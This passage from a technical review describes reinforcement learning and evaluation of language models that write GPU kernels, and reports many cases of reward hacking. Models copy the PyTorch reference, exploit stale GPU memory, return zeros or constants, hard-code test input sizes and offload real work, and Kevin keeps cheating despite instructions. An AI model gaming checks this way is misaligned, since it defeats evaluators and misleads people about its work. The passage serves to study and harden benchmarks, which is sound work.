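By default, PyTorch runs in "eager" mode, with a separate kernel for each operation. Each kernel writes its result to main memory, and the next one reads it back. On Level 2, a model can avoid much of this traffic by fusing the operations into one kernel that applies them all while the numbers are still in fast memory. Level 1 can be harder than Level 2 because there is often nothing to fuse, and the model has to beat a matrix multiplication that NVIDIA's engineers have tuned for years.

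The evaluator compares each kernel's output with PyTorch's on random inputs. According to *The FM Agent* (2025), it originally used a tolerance of 0.01 and timed each kernel ten times after one warm-up run. FM Agent's developers tightened the tolerance to 0.0001 and increased the counts to 128 timed runs and 32 warm-up runs. Each task fixes its input size, so a kernel that passes may be slow or wrong at other sizes.

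KernelBench combines correctness and speed in one measure:

fast_p = share of tasks whose kernel is correct and has a speedup greater than p

Suppose a model writes kernels for four tasks, with speedups of 0.8×, 1.1×, 1.6× and 5×, and the 5× kernel gives wrong answers. Then fast_1 is 50% and fast_1.5 is 25%.

PyTorch has a compiler, torch.compile, which fuses many operations automatically. A kernel that beats PyTorch's eager mode may therefore be no faster than what a user would get by turning the compiler on. Later projects, including *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) and SOL-ExecBench, re-examine such results or apply stronger checks.

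### Kevin: several turns per kernel

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a model to write kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for GPUs. They started from QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, and trained it on 180 tasks from Levels 1 and 2. Programmers usually improve a kernel over many rounds of testing, so the training does the same:

1. The model reads a PyTorch program, reasons about it, and writes a kernel and a short summary of its changes.
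2. The evaluator looks for forbidden shortcuts, compiles the kernel, compares its output with PyTorch's and times it if it is correct.
3. The model receives the error message or the speedup, together with its earlier kernels and summaries, and writes a new version.
4. After four such turns, the trainer scores all the kernels and adjusts the model's weights.

The model's input does not include its earlier reasoning in full, because that reasoning could reach 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) within a few turns, more than the model can process at once. Each training step covers eight tasks with 16 parallel attempts at each, and these attempts produce 512 kernels in total. The final run had 40 steps.

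The score of a single kernel is

S = 0.3 + (PyTorch's time / kernel's time) if the kernel is correct, and 0 otherwise

A correct kernel earns a reward of 0.3 plus its speedup over PyTorch, so one that matches PyTorch scores 1.3 and one that is twice as fast scores 2.3. Baronio and colleagues chose the 0.3 bonus by trial and error. With a bonus of 1, the model concentrated on safe kernels and explored faster ones less. With no bonus, the reward stopped rising. When they gave partial credit for code that compiled, the model produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong answers.

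A slow or broken kernel can still be a useful step towards a fast one, so each turn also receives credit for what comes after it. The credit for turn t is

R_t = S_t + γ·S_(t+1) + γ²·S_(t+2) + …

where γ = 0.4. The table applies this formula to the first four turns of a published example, a three-dimensional convolution followed by three simple operations. The example comes from testing the finished model, so the credits only show what training would have assigned.

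| Turn | Result | Score | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct, 1.06× | 1.36 | 1.60 |
| 2 | Did not compile | 0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | Correct, 0.61× | 0.91 | 1.51 |
| 4 | Correct, 1.19× | 1.49 | 1.49 |

In turn 3, the model reordered the loops to read memory more efficiently, but this made the kernel slower. In turn 4, it tried the same idea again and implemented it correctly. The slow kernel from turn 3 received slightly more credit than the fast one from turn 4. In turn 7, the model hard-coded the dimensions of the convolution filter, which let the compiler unroll three loops, and the speedup rose to 1.93×.

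The trainer then takes each turn's credit, subtracts the average credit for the same task, and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update favours or discourages that turn. This method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO).

Baronio and colleagues tested Kevin on 100 tasks outside its training set, including 80 they built in the style of KernelBench. The baseline is PyTorch in eager mode. For each task, the table uses the best result from 16 attempts of eight turns each, and a task with no correct kernel counts as 0×.

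| Model | Tasks solved correctly | Mean speedup | fast_1 | fast_1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, before training | 56% | 0.53× | 23% | 10% |
| Trained on single turns | 82% | 0.85× | 43% | 16% |
| Kevin | 82% | 1.10× | 43% | 20% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 38% | 0.78× | 21% | 13% |

Kevin beat PyTorch on fewer than half the tasks, even with 128 kernels to choose from. A single eight-turn attempt produced a correct kernel 46% of the time, with a mean speedup of 0.40×. Kevin's training over several turns helped mainly when it could revise its work. When each model made 128 independent single-turn attempts, the model trained on single turns had a slightly higher speedup, 0.70× compared with Kevin's 0.65×.

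Long training also made the model unstable. QwQ-32B always begins its reasoning with "Okay," but after about 40 training steps it started to write openings such as "Okay Amigos". These became more common about 15 steps before the output turned into repetitive nonsense, so Baronio and colleagues used them as a warning sign. Limiting the size of each update delayed the collapse until step 100.

### How Kevin's training was cheated

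In early experiments, a smaller model with 7 billion weights often earned its reward by running PyTorch. It copied the reference program, defined its answer as a renamed copy of the reference, or wrote a broken kernel inside an error handler that called PyTorch when the kernel failed. All three methods gave correct outputs at about 1× speed, for a score of about 1.3.

GRPO strongly reinforces such tricks when the task is too hard for the model. If 15 of 16 kernels score 0 and the other copies PyTorch, the copy's advantage is √15, or about 3.9 standard deviations, however small its positive score. Baronio and colleagues therefore switched to a stronger starting model, which could earn rewards without these tricks. They also gave a score of 0 to any answer containing PyTorch's neural-network operators, an error handler or Python's "pass" statement, which the renamed copies relied on.

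They found a less obvious fault in KernelBench's evaluator. It ran the reference first, and the candidate's output could then occupy the same memory, which still held the correct answer. A kernel that computed only part of the output would therefore pass. They fixed this by running the candidate before the reference. They also enlarged the inputs of some tasks, because starting a kernel takes a fixed amount of time, which had made up much of the measurement.

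*StitchCUDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) later tested Kevin on 50 KernelBench tasks with 15 rounds of revision. On the same type of GPU that Baronio and colleagues had used, Kevin solved 9 of 20 tasks on Level 1 and 10 of 20 on Level 2, with mean speedups of 0.62× and 0.53×. It solved 2 of 10 on Level 3, which was not part of its training. These results are close to what Baronio and colleagues report for a single attempt, though far below 82% and 1.10×. The *StitchCUDA* results may still overstate Kevin's ability, because it had trained on 90% of the original tasks on Levels 1 and 2. *CudaForge* (2025) also reports better results than Kevin's on KernelBench. Both comparisons come from developers of competing systems.

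Li and colleagues also found that Kevin still cheated when they used it as the programmer in their own system of cooperating models, despite instructions not to copy PyTorch or hard-code outputs. It cheated at least once on 22 of the 50 tasks, and in all 15 rounds on four of them. Qwen3-32B, a general model in the same role, cheated on 10 tasks and never in every round. The results show that the filters had not eliminated Kevin's cheating, but they do not prove that its training caused the extra cheating, because Kevin was trained from a different model. Li and colleagues argue that strict text filters reject honest kernels, while loose ones miss tricks such as stored outputs.

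### Dr. Kernel: correcting the advantage

In *Dr. Kernel*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 and 14 billion weights to write Triton kernels over three turns. They noticed that GRPO's comparisons are biased because it compares each kernel with a group average that includes that kernel.

Suppose four kernels receive rewards of 0, 0, 1.3 and 2.3. Their average is 0.9, so the best kernel's advantage is 2.3 − 0.9 = 1.4, before any division by the standard deviation. If its reward were compared with the average of the other three, 0.43, its advantage would be 1.87. Including the best kernel's own reward in the average therefore reduces its advantage by a quarter.

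The general result follows from the policy-gradient update, which, as in MLGO, multiplies the advantage of an action a by ∇ log π(a). Subtracting a number that does not depend on a leaves the expected update unchanged, because

Σ_a π(a) · ∇ log π(a) = Σ_a ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0

But a group average over N kernels contains 1/N of the kernel's own reward, which depends on a. Subtracting this average shrinks the expected update to (1 − 1/N) times its proper size. Liu and colleagues remove the bias by comparing each kernel's reward with the average reward of the other kernels.

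In the example, this multiplies all four advantages by 4/3. If every group had the same size, the correction would have the same effect as taking larger training steps. But groups shrink in later turns because some attempts end early or run out of context. Without the correction, a group of 16 loses 6% of its update and a group of two loses half, so the model learns too little from later turns. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, training with the ordinary group average stopped improving after about 200 steps, while the corrected version was more stable and reached higher fast_1 scores at every turn.

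*Toward Better HIP Kernel Generation for AMD GPUs*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes training another model with the same correction. This is evidence that the method is useful, but it does not test Dr. Kernel's speedups.

### Lazy optimisation

Liu and colleagues found two kinds of false success, the first of which was cheating. Some answers contained a Triton kernel that the program never called, which satisfied a rule that the code must include one. Others skipped the real computation when PyTorch was in training mode, the default during evaluation. The new evaluator records which Triton kernels run, times the program in both training and normal modes, and rejects it if no Triton kernel runs in either. Progress stopped after about 50 steps without this check. When the check was used, cheating fell from about 20% to 3% of Level 2 answers during training.

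The other problem, called lazy optimisation, was that a model would write a correct kernel for a trivial part of the task and leave the slow part to PyTorch. In one case, the model replaced only a summation, which took 0.014% of the program's GPU time, so the kernel was legitimate but made almost no difference to the program's speed.

The reward in Dr. Kernel encourages the model to write lazy kernels. A correct kernel earns 1 plus its speedup, with the speedup capped at 3, so a lazy kernel that only matches PyTorch's speed earns 2 with little risk. Attempting a kernel that runs 1.5 times as fast earns 2.5 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, so the attempt has to succeed more than 80% of the time to have a higher expected reward.

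To counter this, Liu and colleagues measure what fraction of the program's GPU time is spent in the model's own kernels, and add this fraction to the reward for correct answers. They also discard training examples with a fraction below 0.3, keep all those above 0.4, and keep a share of those in between that rises with the fraction. In a better answer, the model's kernels took up 86% of the GPU time, though the convolution still ran in PyTorch.

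The new reward can favour a slower program, although Liu and colleagues argue that the speedup still dominates and that the model therefore cannot gain from slow kernels that merely take up time. A correct kernel that does all the work at half PyTorch's speed scores 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, while a lazy one with a 1.05× speedup scores about 2.05. The reward may nonetheless be useful for encouraging the model to attempt the hard part.

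For the 8-billion-weight model, the share of Level 2 kernels with a speedup of at least 1.2× rose from 5.6% before reinforcement learning to 20.0% after the full training method. Liu and colleagues first stabilised the training, which did not raise the maximum share, and then added the time-based reward and filter, which did.

The gains look very different against torch.compile:

| Model | Level 2 kernels at least 1.2× as fast as eager mode | At least 1.2× as fast as torch.compile |
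|---|---|---|
| Dr. Kernel, 8 billion weights | 20.0% | 0.8% |
| Dr. Kernel, 14 billion weights | 25.6% | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5 | 28.6% | 3.6% |

Most of the 1.2× speedups on Level 2 therefore disappear once PyTorch's own compiler is switched on. The larger model reached 47.8% against eager mode when it was given extra turns and scored on its best kernel from any of them. Liu and colleagues compare this with GPT-5's 28.6%, but GPT-5 had at most three turns and was not scored on the best of them. They have published their code and models, so others can repeat the measurements.

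### TritonRL: separate rewards for plan and code

*TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts more effort into deciding which answers can earn a reward. A rule-based program first confirms that the answer contains a Triton kernel, then that the code calls it and does not hand the main computation to PyTorch. A larger language model also reads the code and judges whether it really does the task. Compilation, five random tests and timing count towards the reward only if the answer passes these checks.

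These checks caught answers that only copied data in a dummy kernel while PyTorch multiplied the matrices, and answers that returned constants instead of computing the results. The table shows how often at least one of ten answers was correct, both with all the checks and without the checks for dummy kernels and delegated work.

| Model | Level 1, all checks | Level 1, fewer checks | Level 2, all checks | Level 2, fewer checks |
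|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 23% | 25% | 0% | 56% |
| AutoTriton | 57% | 87% | 1% | 94% |
| TritonRL | 78% | 81% | 23% | 77% |
| TritonRL, different teacher and more varied inputs | 88% | 88% | 28% | 37% |

AutoTriton is an earlier model that another group trained with a reward for correctness alone. On Level 2, it passes nearly all tasks under the weaker checks but very few under the stronger ones. TritonRL's training largely removed this gap between the two results on Level 1, the kind of task it practised, but in the first version much of the gap remained on Level 2. The second version learned from a different language model's examples before reinforcement learning, and its gap was much smaller.

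Some of this "cheating" would be sensible engineering in other settings. A programmer might leave a convolution to NVIDIA's library and write a kernel for the rest. It counts as failure here because the aim is to train a model to write the kernel itself.

TritonRL also divides the reward between two parts of each answer. The model first writes a plan for making the program fast, then the code. The plan's reward is the speedup, capped at 2, while the code's reward depends only on correctness, so code that faithfully implements a slow plan isn't penalised for being slow. However, a good plan followed by buggy code still earns nothing, because an incorrect program has no speedup. Woo and colleagues partly compensate by giving updates to the plan a tenth of the weight, which gives the model time to learn to carry out its plans.

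The benefit of the split seems modest. On Level 1, it produced correct kernels for 78% of tasks, compared with 75% for the best single reward, and kernels at least as fast as PyTorch for 36%, compared with 35%. A reward based only on speed produced slightly more kernels that were twice as fast as PyTorch (15%, compared with 13% for the split).

Liu and colleagues object that a language model is an imprecise judge, and prefer to record which kernels run. That record does not show whether a kernel is useful or trivial. A language model can read the code to assess this, but may be mistaken. Woo and colleagues measured TritonRL's speedups themselves, and no outside group appears to have checked them.

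### CUDA Agent: beating the compiler

*CUDA Agent* (2026), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, takes the same approach much further. The model works as an agent in a programming environment with its own tools, for up to 200 turns and 128,000 tokens. It trains on synthetic tasks ranging from easy to hard.

Its developers report that it beat torch.compile on 246 of 250 tasks, including all of Levels 1 and 2 and 92% of Level 3. Before this training, the model beat torch.compile on only 27.2% of tasks, with an average speedup of 0.69×, according to a secondary account in gmagazine. If the new figures hold up, they are far stronger than Dr. Kernel's, and against the harder baseline. However, a win rate does not measure the size of each gain, and the same limits on KernelBench's tests and input sizes apply.

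An agent that can run commands has more ways to cheat. *MusaCoder* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that known tricks include changing the benchmark's settings, calling forbidden PyTorch functions and using asynchronous execution to avoid the timer. A GPU can keep working after the main program has moved on, so a timer that doesn't wait for it may stop too early. gmagazine reports that CUDA Agent runs in a sandbox with locked permissions. This should make it harder to tamper with the tests.

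*AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reused CUDA Agent's 6,000 training tasks to create training data for AMD's GPUs, keeping 5,388 after removing incomplete records. It checked its own kernels on AMD hardware, so its results don't measure CUDA Agent's speedups on NVIDIA's GPUs. Nobody seems to have independently reproduced CUDA Agent's results of 100%, 100% and 92%.

### KernelZero: a model that sets its own tasks

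Kevin was trained on only 180 tasks, and a fixed set becomes less useful as a model improves. The model learns little from tasks it always solves or never solves, because every kernel in the group then gets the same score and the advantages are all zero. *KernelZero* (2026) addresses this with two roles, a Proposer that creates tasks and a Coder that writes kernels for them. Training alternates between the two so that tasks can become harder as the Coder improves, without people writing a new set at each stage.

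The resulting model has 7 billion weights. On its first attempt, it wrote correct CUDA kernels for 75.8% of Level 1 tasks and 69.6% of Level 2. For Triton, the figures were 77.2% and 72.5%. These figures don't measure speed, and TritonRL's results show how much such rates can depend on what counts as a valid kernel. As with CUDA Agent, no outside group seems to have confirmed the results.

A Proposer also makes a new kind of false success possible, because it sets the specification for each task it proposes. Suppose it proposes a program that subtracts the average from each number in a list and then adds up the results. In exact arithmetic the answer is always 0, so a kernel that returns 0 without reading its input is correct and extremely fast. No equivalence check would reject it, and the Coder would earn a large reward without learning to write better kernels.

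## Speedups that did not survive checking: the AI CUDA Engineer and KernelBench

Kevin's developers found their model cheating during training and fixed the evaluator. Other groups discovered problems only after publishing their speedups. When researchers re-examined KernelBench results in 2025 and 2026, many of the speedups shrank or disappeared. The best-known case is Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up that had to correct its own announcement within days.

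### Sakana AI's announcement

Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *The AI CUDA Engineer*, presented a system that turns PyTorch programs into CUDA kernels. It uses existing language models without training them, and works in four stages:

1. A model rewrites the PyTorch program as a plain function that takes the network's weights as inputs.
2. A model translates the function into CUDA and revises it until its output matches PyTorch's.
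3. An evolutionary search makes the kernel faster. In each round, several models see up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and propose new ones. Some prompts ask them to combine ideas from different kernels.
4. An archive stores the results, so that the models can look at kernels from similar tasks when they start a new one.

Each kernel cost about $15 and took less than two hours to produce. Although no model's weights change, the search can reinforce cheating. A kernel that fools the evaluator looks correct and very fast, so it appears in the next prompt as the best example to build on.

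The announcement of 20 February 2025, which Clark (2025) quoted at the time in *Import AI 401*, claimed speedups of 10 to 100× over PyTorch, including PyTorch's own compiler. Lange and colleagues reported 381× for one operation and 147× for another on the system's project page. The median speedup over PyTorch's eager mode was much smaller, at 1.34× across all 250 KernelBench tasks and 1.52× across the 186 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch.

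Readers tested the published kernels almost immediately. One user on X measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had claimed a speedup, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Another, known as main_horse, found that some kernels passed the correctness check without doing the required computation. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) describes kernels that reused results from an earlier PyTorch run.

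Kevin's developers later fixed a fault of this kind in KernelBench's evaluator. PyTorch doesn't erase GPU memory when freeing it, so a kernel's output can occupy memory that still holds the correct answer.

By 24 February, Sakana had admitted the problem and apologised. In its statement, it said that the memory exploit had worked "in a number of cases" and that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. In the revised paper, Sakana credits main_horse and refers to "a small percentage of cases", but it gives no number in either document. It also drops the 381× and 147× claims, and instead claims speedups of at least 50× for fused 3D convolutions and for multiplication by a diagonal matrix. The medians are the same as on the project page, possibly because a few false results barely move a median, but Sakana doesn't say in the paper whether it recalculated them.

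Sakana's chief executive, David Ha, then gave a much lower estimate, expecting gains of 10% to 100% (1.1× to 2×), according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*.

### Sakana's stricter benchmark

In September 2025, Lange, Sun and colleagues tested a newer version of the system on KernelBench's first two levels (*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). The average speedup was 3.13× on all 200 tasks but 1.49× after they removed the tasks they considered faulty.

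They removed tasks whose outputs were all close to zero, hardly varied or hardly depended on the input. They also asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to identify tasks whose PyTorch program was wasteful. Of the 88 tasks on their lists, 74 are labelled "inefficient baseline", so the 1.49× figure depends heavily on one model's judgement of which programs were wasteful.

Two of the fastest kernels show why such tasks matter:

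- One ran 51 times as fast as PyTorch at multiplying a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. The reference builds the full diagonal matrix, which is almost entirely zeros, and performs a general matrix multiplication. The kernel multiplies each row of the second matrix by a single number.
- The other ran 124 times as fast on a 3D convolution followed by an average and a softmax. Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. In this task, each list has only one number, so the answer is always 1, and the kernel has that value built in. The result of the convolution then makes no difference.

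Both kernels give the right answer, but a programmer who needed these results would never have run the slow version. In a plain average over 200 tasks, two such results would contribute about 0.87 of the 3.13×. The two kernels also resemble the two examples that the revised February paper still gave for speedups of at least 50×.

False speedups on KernelBench mostly have one of three causes. The baseline may be slower than what a sensible user would run, as in these two tasks. The test inputs may be so narrow that an incorrect program passes, or the output comparison may be so loose that it accepts wrong numbers. Sakana's memory exploit instead relied on a bug in the evaluator, which no choice of inputs or tolerance would have reliably fixed.

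Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark, robust-kbench, to make such results harder to get. It tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting weights, measures time in more than one way, and uses tasks from real networks such as ResNet-18 and Llama. It also covers the backward pass, which computes how to change the weights during training. Language models screen the kernels for likely errors before they are tested on the GPU. On this benchmark, the best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch in the forward pass, with smaller gains in the backward pass.

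The search still timed each kernel at a single size. Kernels for simple operations such as layer normalisation lost speed at sizes they had not been optimised for, while those for a ResNet block kept their advantage.

KernelBench's own developers revised it too. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that dozens of tasks on the first two levels finished within microseconds on an H100 GPU. When tasks are this short, the fixed time needed to start a kernel can hide differences between good and bad kernels. If starting takes 5 microseconds and computing takes 1, a kernel that computes twice as fast appears only 1.09 times as fast. The revision also flags results suspiciously close to the hardware's limits.

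### Seven models against a faster baseline

The most detailed re-examination is *KernelBench-Verified*, a July 2026 study from Meta and Stanford. It tested seven language models on KernelBench's 250 tasks and kept each model's fastest correct kernel from five independent attempts per task. The models received no feedback and could not revise their code. The study then changed the evaluation's baseline and test inputs.

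The new baseline uses Tensor Cores, units in NVIDIA's GPUs that multiply small blocks of matrices very quickly. They can process 32-bit numbers if the GPU first rounds the numbers to a shorter format called TF32. One PyTorch setting turns this on and can make large matrix multiplications up to eight times as fast. KernelBench had left the setting off, so a kernel could appear to beat PyTorch just by calling NVIDIA's library with TF32 turned on.

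The new tests run each kernel on the original random inputs and on three copies of them, multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. A kernel must pass on all four, but only its time on the original inputs counts. The developers also removed three tasks whose answer is always zero, including one that replaces every positive number with 0 and then every negative number with 0. GPT-5.5 had exploited all three by just returning zeros, for speedups of 34× to 235×.

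With both changes, GPT-5.5's mean speedup fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, and no model's mean reached 1× on any level. The means cover only the tasks that a model solved correctly. They are geometric, so a 2× speedup and a 0.5× slowdown average to 1×.

| Model | Tasks solved correctly | Speedup, all levels | Speedup, Level 2 | Speedup, Level 2 with 16-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 0.88× | 0.85× | 1.63× |
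| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.7% | 0.80× | 0.73× | 1.24× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.9% | 0.61× | 0.57× | 1.08× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | 0.60× | 0.62× | 0.98× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.3% | 0.57× | 0.60× | 0.81× |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.48× | 0.65× | 1.19× |
| Kimi K2.6 | 93.5% | 0.47× | 0.62× | 1.10× |

GPT-5.5 still beat PyTorch on 53% of tasks, but its mean speedup was below 1× because it lost more on the other tasks than it gained on these.

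The baseline and the wrong kernels contributed very differently to GPT-5.5's fall on the first two levels:

| | Original speedup | Lost to the faster baseline | Lost to wrong kernels | Final speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.37× | 23% | 15% | 0.90× |
| Level 2 | 1.67× | 47% | 3% | 0.85× |

On Level 2, where most programs contain a matrix multiplication or convolution, nearly all of the loss came from the baseline. On Level 1, wrong kernels accounted for more of the loss, because many tasks are simple operations that are easy to fake and unaffected by TF32.

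The results are similar when counted by task. On 53 of the 250 tasks, at least one model's speedup fell by half or more because of the new baseline alone. On 29 tasks, 26 of them in Level 1, only the new inputs made a difference, by showing that at least one model's kernel was wrong. Six tasks had both problems.

The results with 16-bit numbers suggest that the models can produce real speedups. PyTorch uses Tensor Cores for these numbers by default, so a kernel can't beat it just by switching them on, yet five of the seven models still beat PyTorch on Level 2. Multiplication is faster in this format, so moving intermediate results to and from memory takes a larger share of the total time, and fusing operations saves more. But the models solved fewer tasks, and GPT-5.5 fell from 99.0% to 84.5% on Level 2.

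The new baseline may also be too harsh on some kernels. The developers acknowledge that it penalises those that use NVIDIA's library for matrix multiplication. One such kernel, written by GPT-5.5, fused the four operations that followed the multiplication but ran at only 0.21× PyTorch's speed. The developers explain that fusion could save at most 0.15 of 0.95 milliseconds, but that doesn't explain why the kernel was nearly five times slower. It may have multiplied in full precision while PyTorch used TF32, in which case changing one setting could remove much of the gap.

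In another respect the baseline is generous, since it uses eager mode and not torch.compile.

### Kernels that fit the test inputs

The largest false speedup in the study was for ReLU, which changes only negative numbers. KernelBench tests it on a 4,096 × 393,216 matrix of random numbers between 0 and 1. None is negative, so the correct output is identical to the input.

GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returns the input unchanged if the matrix has exactly this size, and otherwise runs a normal ReLU. The evaluator recorded a 374× speedup because returning the input moves none of the matrix's data. A kernel that computes the ReLU has to read 1.6 billion numbers and write as many back. This moves 12.9 gigabytes in total, which takes at least 2.7 milliseconds at the H200's full memory speed.

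Testing other matrix sizes would not catch this kernel, because it works correctly on them. Multiplying the original input by −1 would, because the correct output is then zero everywhere, while the kernel returns numbers down to −1. KernelBench's prompt includes the code that generates the test inputs, which gives the model both their size and their range. One result like this raises the geometric mean over 100 tasks by about 6%, compared with a kernel that only matches PyTorch.

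The altered inputs also expose honest mistakes. One GPT-5.5 kernel calculates the variance of a group of numbers as the average of their squares minus the square of their average. The formula is algebraically correct but can fail in 32-bit arithmetic. For 10,000, 10,001 and 10,002, the two quantities are about 100,020,001.67 and 100,020,001. 32-bit arithmetic rounds both to 100,020,000, so the variance comes out as 0 instead of 0.67. The kernel passed on the original inputs but had errors of up to 0.236 when those inputs were multiplied by 3.

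To look for remaining tricks, the developers took the 453 kernels that still beat PyTorch and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to judge the code of each. Both models objected to six kernels. The developers reviewed these and decided that two were legitimate and four were hacks:

| Task | What the kernel does | Speedup | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss, an average over a large matrix | Matches each label with a row instead of a column | 8.3× | The entries are random, so both versions have almost the same average |
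| Cumulative product | Stops when the running product reaches 0 and fills the rest with zeros | 4.3× | Multiplying numbers below 1 soon gives a result too small to store |
| NetVLAD, which summarises image features | Divides by a constant instead of calculating the length of a vector | 1.1× | The length equals that constant unless one of the vector's parts is zero |
| LSTM, a network that reads sequences | Starts from zeros instead of random numbers | 1.02× | After 512 steps, the starting values hardly matter |

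The table arguably makes the problem look worse than it is, because only the hinge loss kernel clearly computes a different function on ordinary data. The second kernel is correct for all finite inputs, since a running product that reaches exactly 0 stays at 0 when multiplied by any finite number. Its speedup still depends on inputs whose product reaches 0 early. The NetVLAD shortcut is also valid except in unusual cases.

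In another way, the count of four is too low. Claude alone flagged eight more kernels, which the developers describe as incorrect simplifications of transposed convolutions that happened to stay within the tolerance. GPT-5.5 alone flagged 34, mostly for how they handled special values such as NaN. Neither model flagged the remaining 405, but that does not prove those kernels are correct.

For the four tasks in the table, the developers removed the input-generating code from the prompt and asked for new kernels. None of the new kernels used the same tricks. The developers did not try this on the whole benchmark, because someone would first have to write a description of each task's inputs by hand.

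### A tolerance larger than the answer

Even with varied inputs, a test can accept a wrong kernel if its tolerance is too large relative to the outputs. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) gives an example from KernelBench's softmax task. Each row has 393,216 numbers, and the outputs in a row add up to 1, so the average output is about 0.0000025. KernelBench accepts errors of up to 0.01 for 16-bit numbers. A kernel that returns only zeros passes, because its errors are at most a few millionths.

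They checked the first 60 tasks on Level 1 and found four with this problem:

| Task | Largest correct output | Zeros pass with 16-bit tolerance (0.01) | Zeros pass with 32-bit tolerance (0.0001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000004 | Yes | Yes |
| Frobenius normalisation | 0.00004 | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum | 0.0036 | Yes | No |
| L2 normalisation | 0.0068 | Yes | No |

Two softmax kernels in Agarwal and colleagues' own experiments had passed this way. One divided each row into 384 pieces of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to each piece. Each row of its output added up to 384 instead of 1, but the outputs averaged about 0.001, which was within the tolerance. The kernel had a speedup of 1.741×, and for two days they believed it was their best result.

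The other kernel wrote only 0.3% of its output and was credited with a 283× speedup. This result was investigated because no kernel could be that much faster at an operation limited by memory speed. KernelBench's cheating filter missed both kernels because it checks for calls to existing libraries, and these kernels made none. The models made this mistake even though no reward had trained them to do so.

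Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring errors relative to the size of the correct output. If y is the reference output and ŷ is the kernel's, they require

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ < 0.02 and max|ŷ − y| / max|y| < 0.05

where ‖y‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the numbers in y. For a kernel that returns only zeros, both ratios are exactly 1, however small the correct outputs are. For the kernel that split its rows, they are in the hundreds.

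The two limits catch different errors. If a softmax kernel leaves 0.03% of its outputs (about 480,000 numbers) at zero, the first ratio is only about 0.017, so the kernel passes that limit, but the second ratio is large because some individual outputs are completely wrong.

They also compare how much of the output each program fills with nonzero numbers, and check known properties, such as whether softmax rows add up to 1. They say each kind of check detects both false successes, but the kernel that split its rows appears to have filled its whole output, so measuring how much it wrote would probably not catch it.

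*KernelBench-Verified* doesn't solve this problem, because it also allows a fixed error (0.001 for 32-bit numbers). An output of all zeros should still pass on softmax and Frobenius normalisation. Multiplying the inputs by 3, 0.01 or −1 doesn't help, because Frobenius normalisation cancels any change of scale and the softmax outputs stay tiny.

A smaller fixed tolerance would cause other problems. When *KernelBench-Verified* reduced its tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's correctness score on Level 1 fell from 99% to 83%, while its mean speedup rose from 0.90× to 1.25×. The mean rose only because the smaller tolerance rejected kernels that add up many numbers in a different order from PyTorch. These tended to be the slow ones, and the mean no longer included their tasks.

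Faulty checks can also hide real improvements. In some tests, Agarwal and colleagues at first gave the reference and the candidate different random weights, which made three correct convolution kernels appear to have errors of 140%. They also withdrew another genuine result because of a badly written timing loop. They found four of the ten measurement errors they report by running a known-good kernel through the whole evaluation.

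After these corrections, they confirmed speedups from GPT-5.6 on 22 of 56 Level 1 tasks, with a median of 1.235× among the 22. The baseline was the fastest of several PyTorch timings, including torch.compile. These speedups are much smaller than the early claims for machine-written kernels, but they passed independent checks.

### Fixed sizes and single attempts

Researchers disagree about whether a kernel should work for every input size. *KernelBench-Verified* deliberately keeps the sizes fixed. One of the two kernels that its judges wrongly called hacks hard-codes a loop over 64 channels, the number in the task. This lets the compiler unroll the loop, as with the filter dimensions that Kevin hard-coded, and the kernel runs 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. Human experts use the same technique, and many networks keep such dimensions fixed once trained.

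Lange and colleagues care more about kernels that stay fast at other sizes, since batch sizes and sequence lengths often change in practice. The two positions are compatible if the specification states which sizes a kernel must support. A specialised kernel should then reject other sizes or pass them to a general version. The 64-channel kernel does neither, and would silently skip any channels beyond the 64th. The false ReLU kernel handles sizes correctly, but it relies on an assumption about the values that the task doesn't allow.

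*KernelBench-Verified* measures what a model writes in a single attempt, without feedback. Its result of 0.88× is therefore weak evidence about agents that can test and revise their code, and it doesn't refute CUDA Agent's claim to beat torch.compile on almost every task. *KernelBench-Verified* expects revision to improve both correctness and speed, but warns that feedback from hidden tests could teach an agent to pass those particular tests without fixing the underlying error. For example, an agent that learns its kernel fails on negated inputs could add a special case for them and leave the rest of the kernel wrong.

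## Stronger checks for machine-written GPU kernels

KernelBench's revised tests still run a kernel on a few inputs and compare its outputs with PyTorch's. Researchers can also compare the kernel's running time with the limits of the hardware, test properties that comparing outputs doesn't check, or replace some tests with algebra or formal proof. Each method catches errors that the others miss.

### A lower bound on running time

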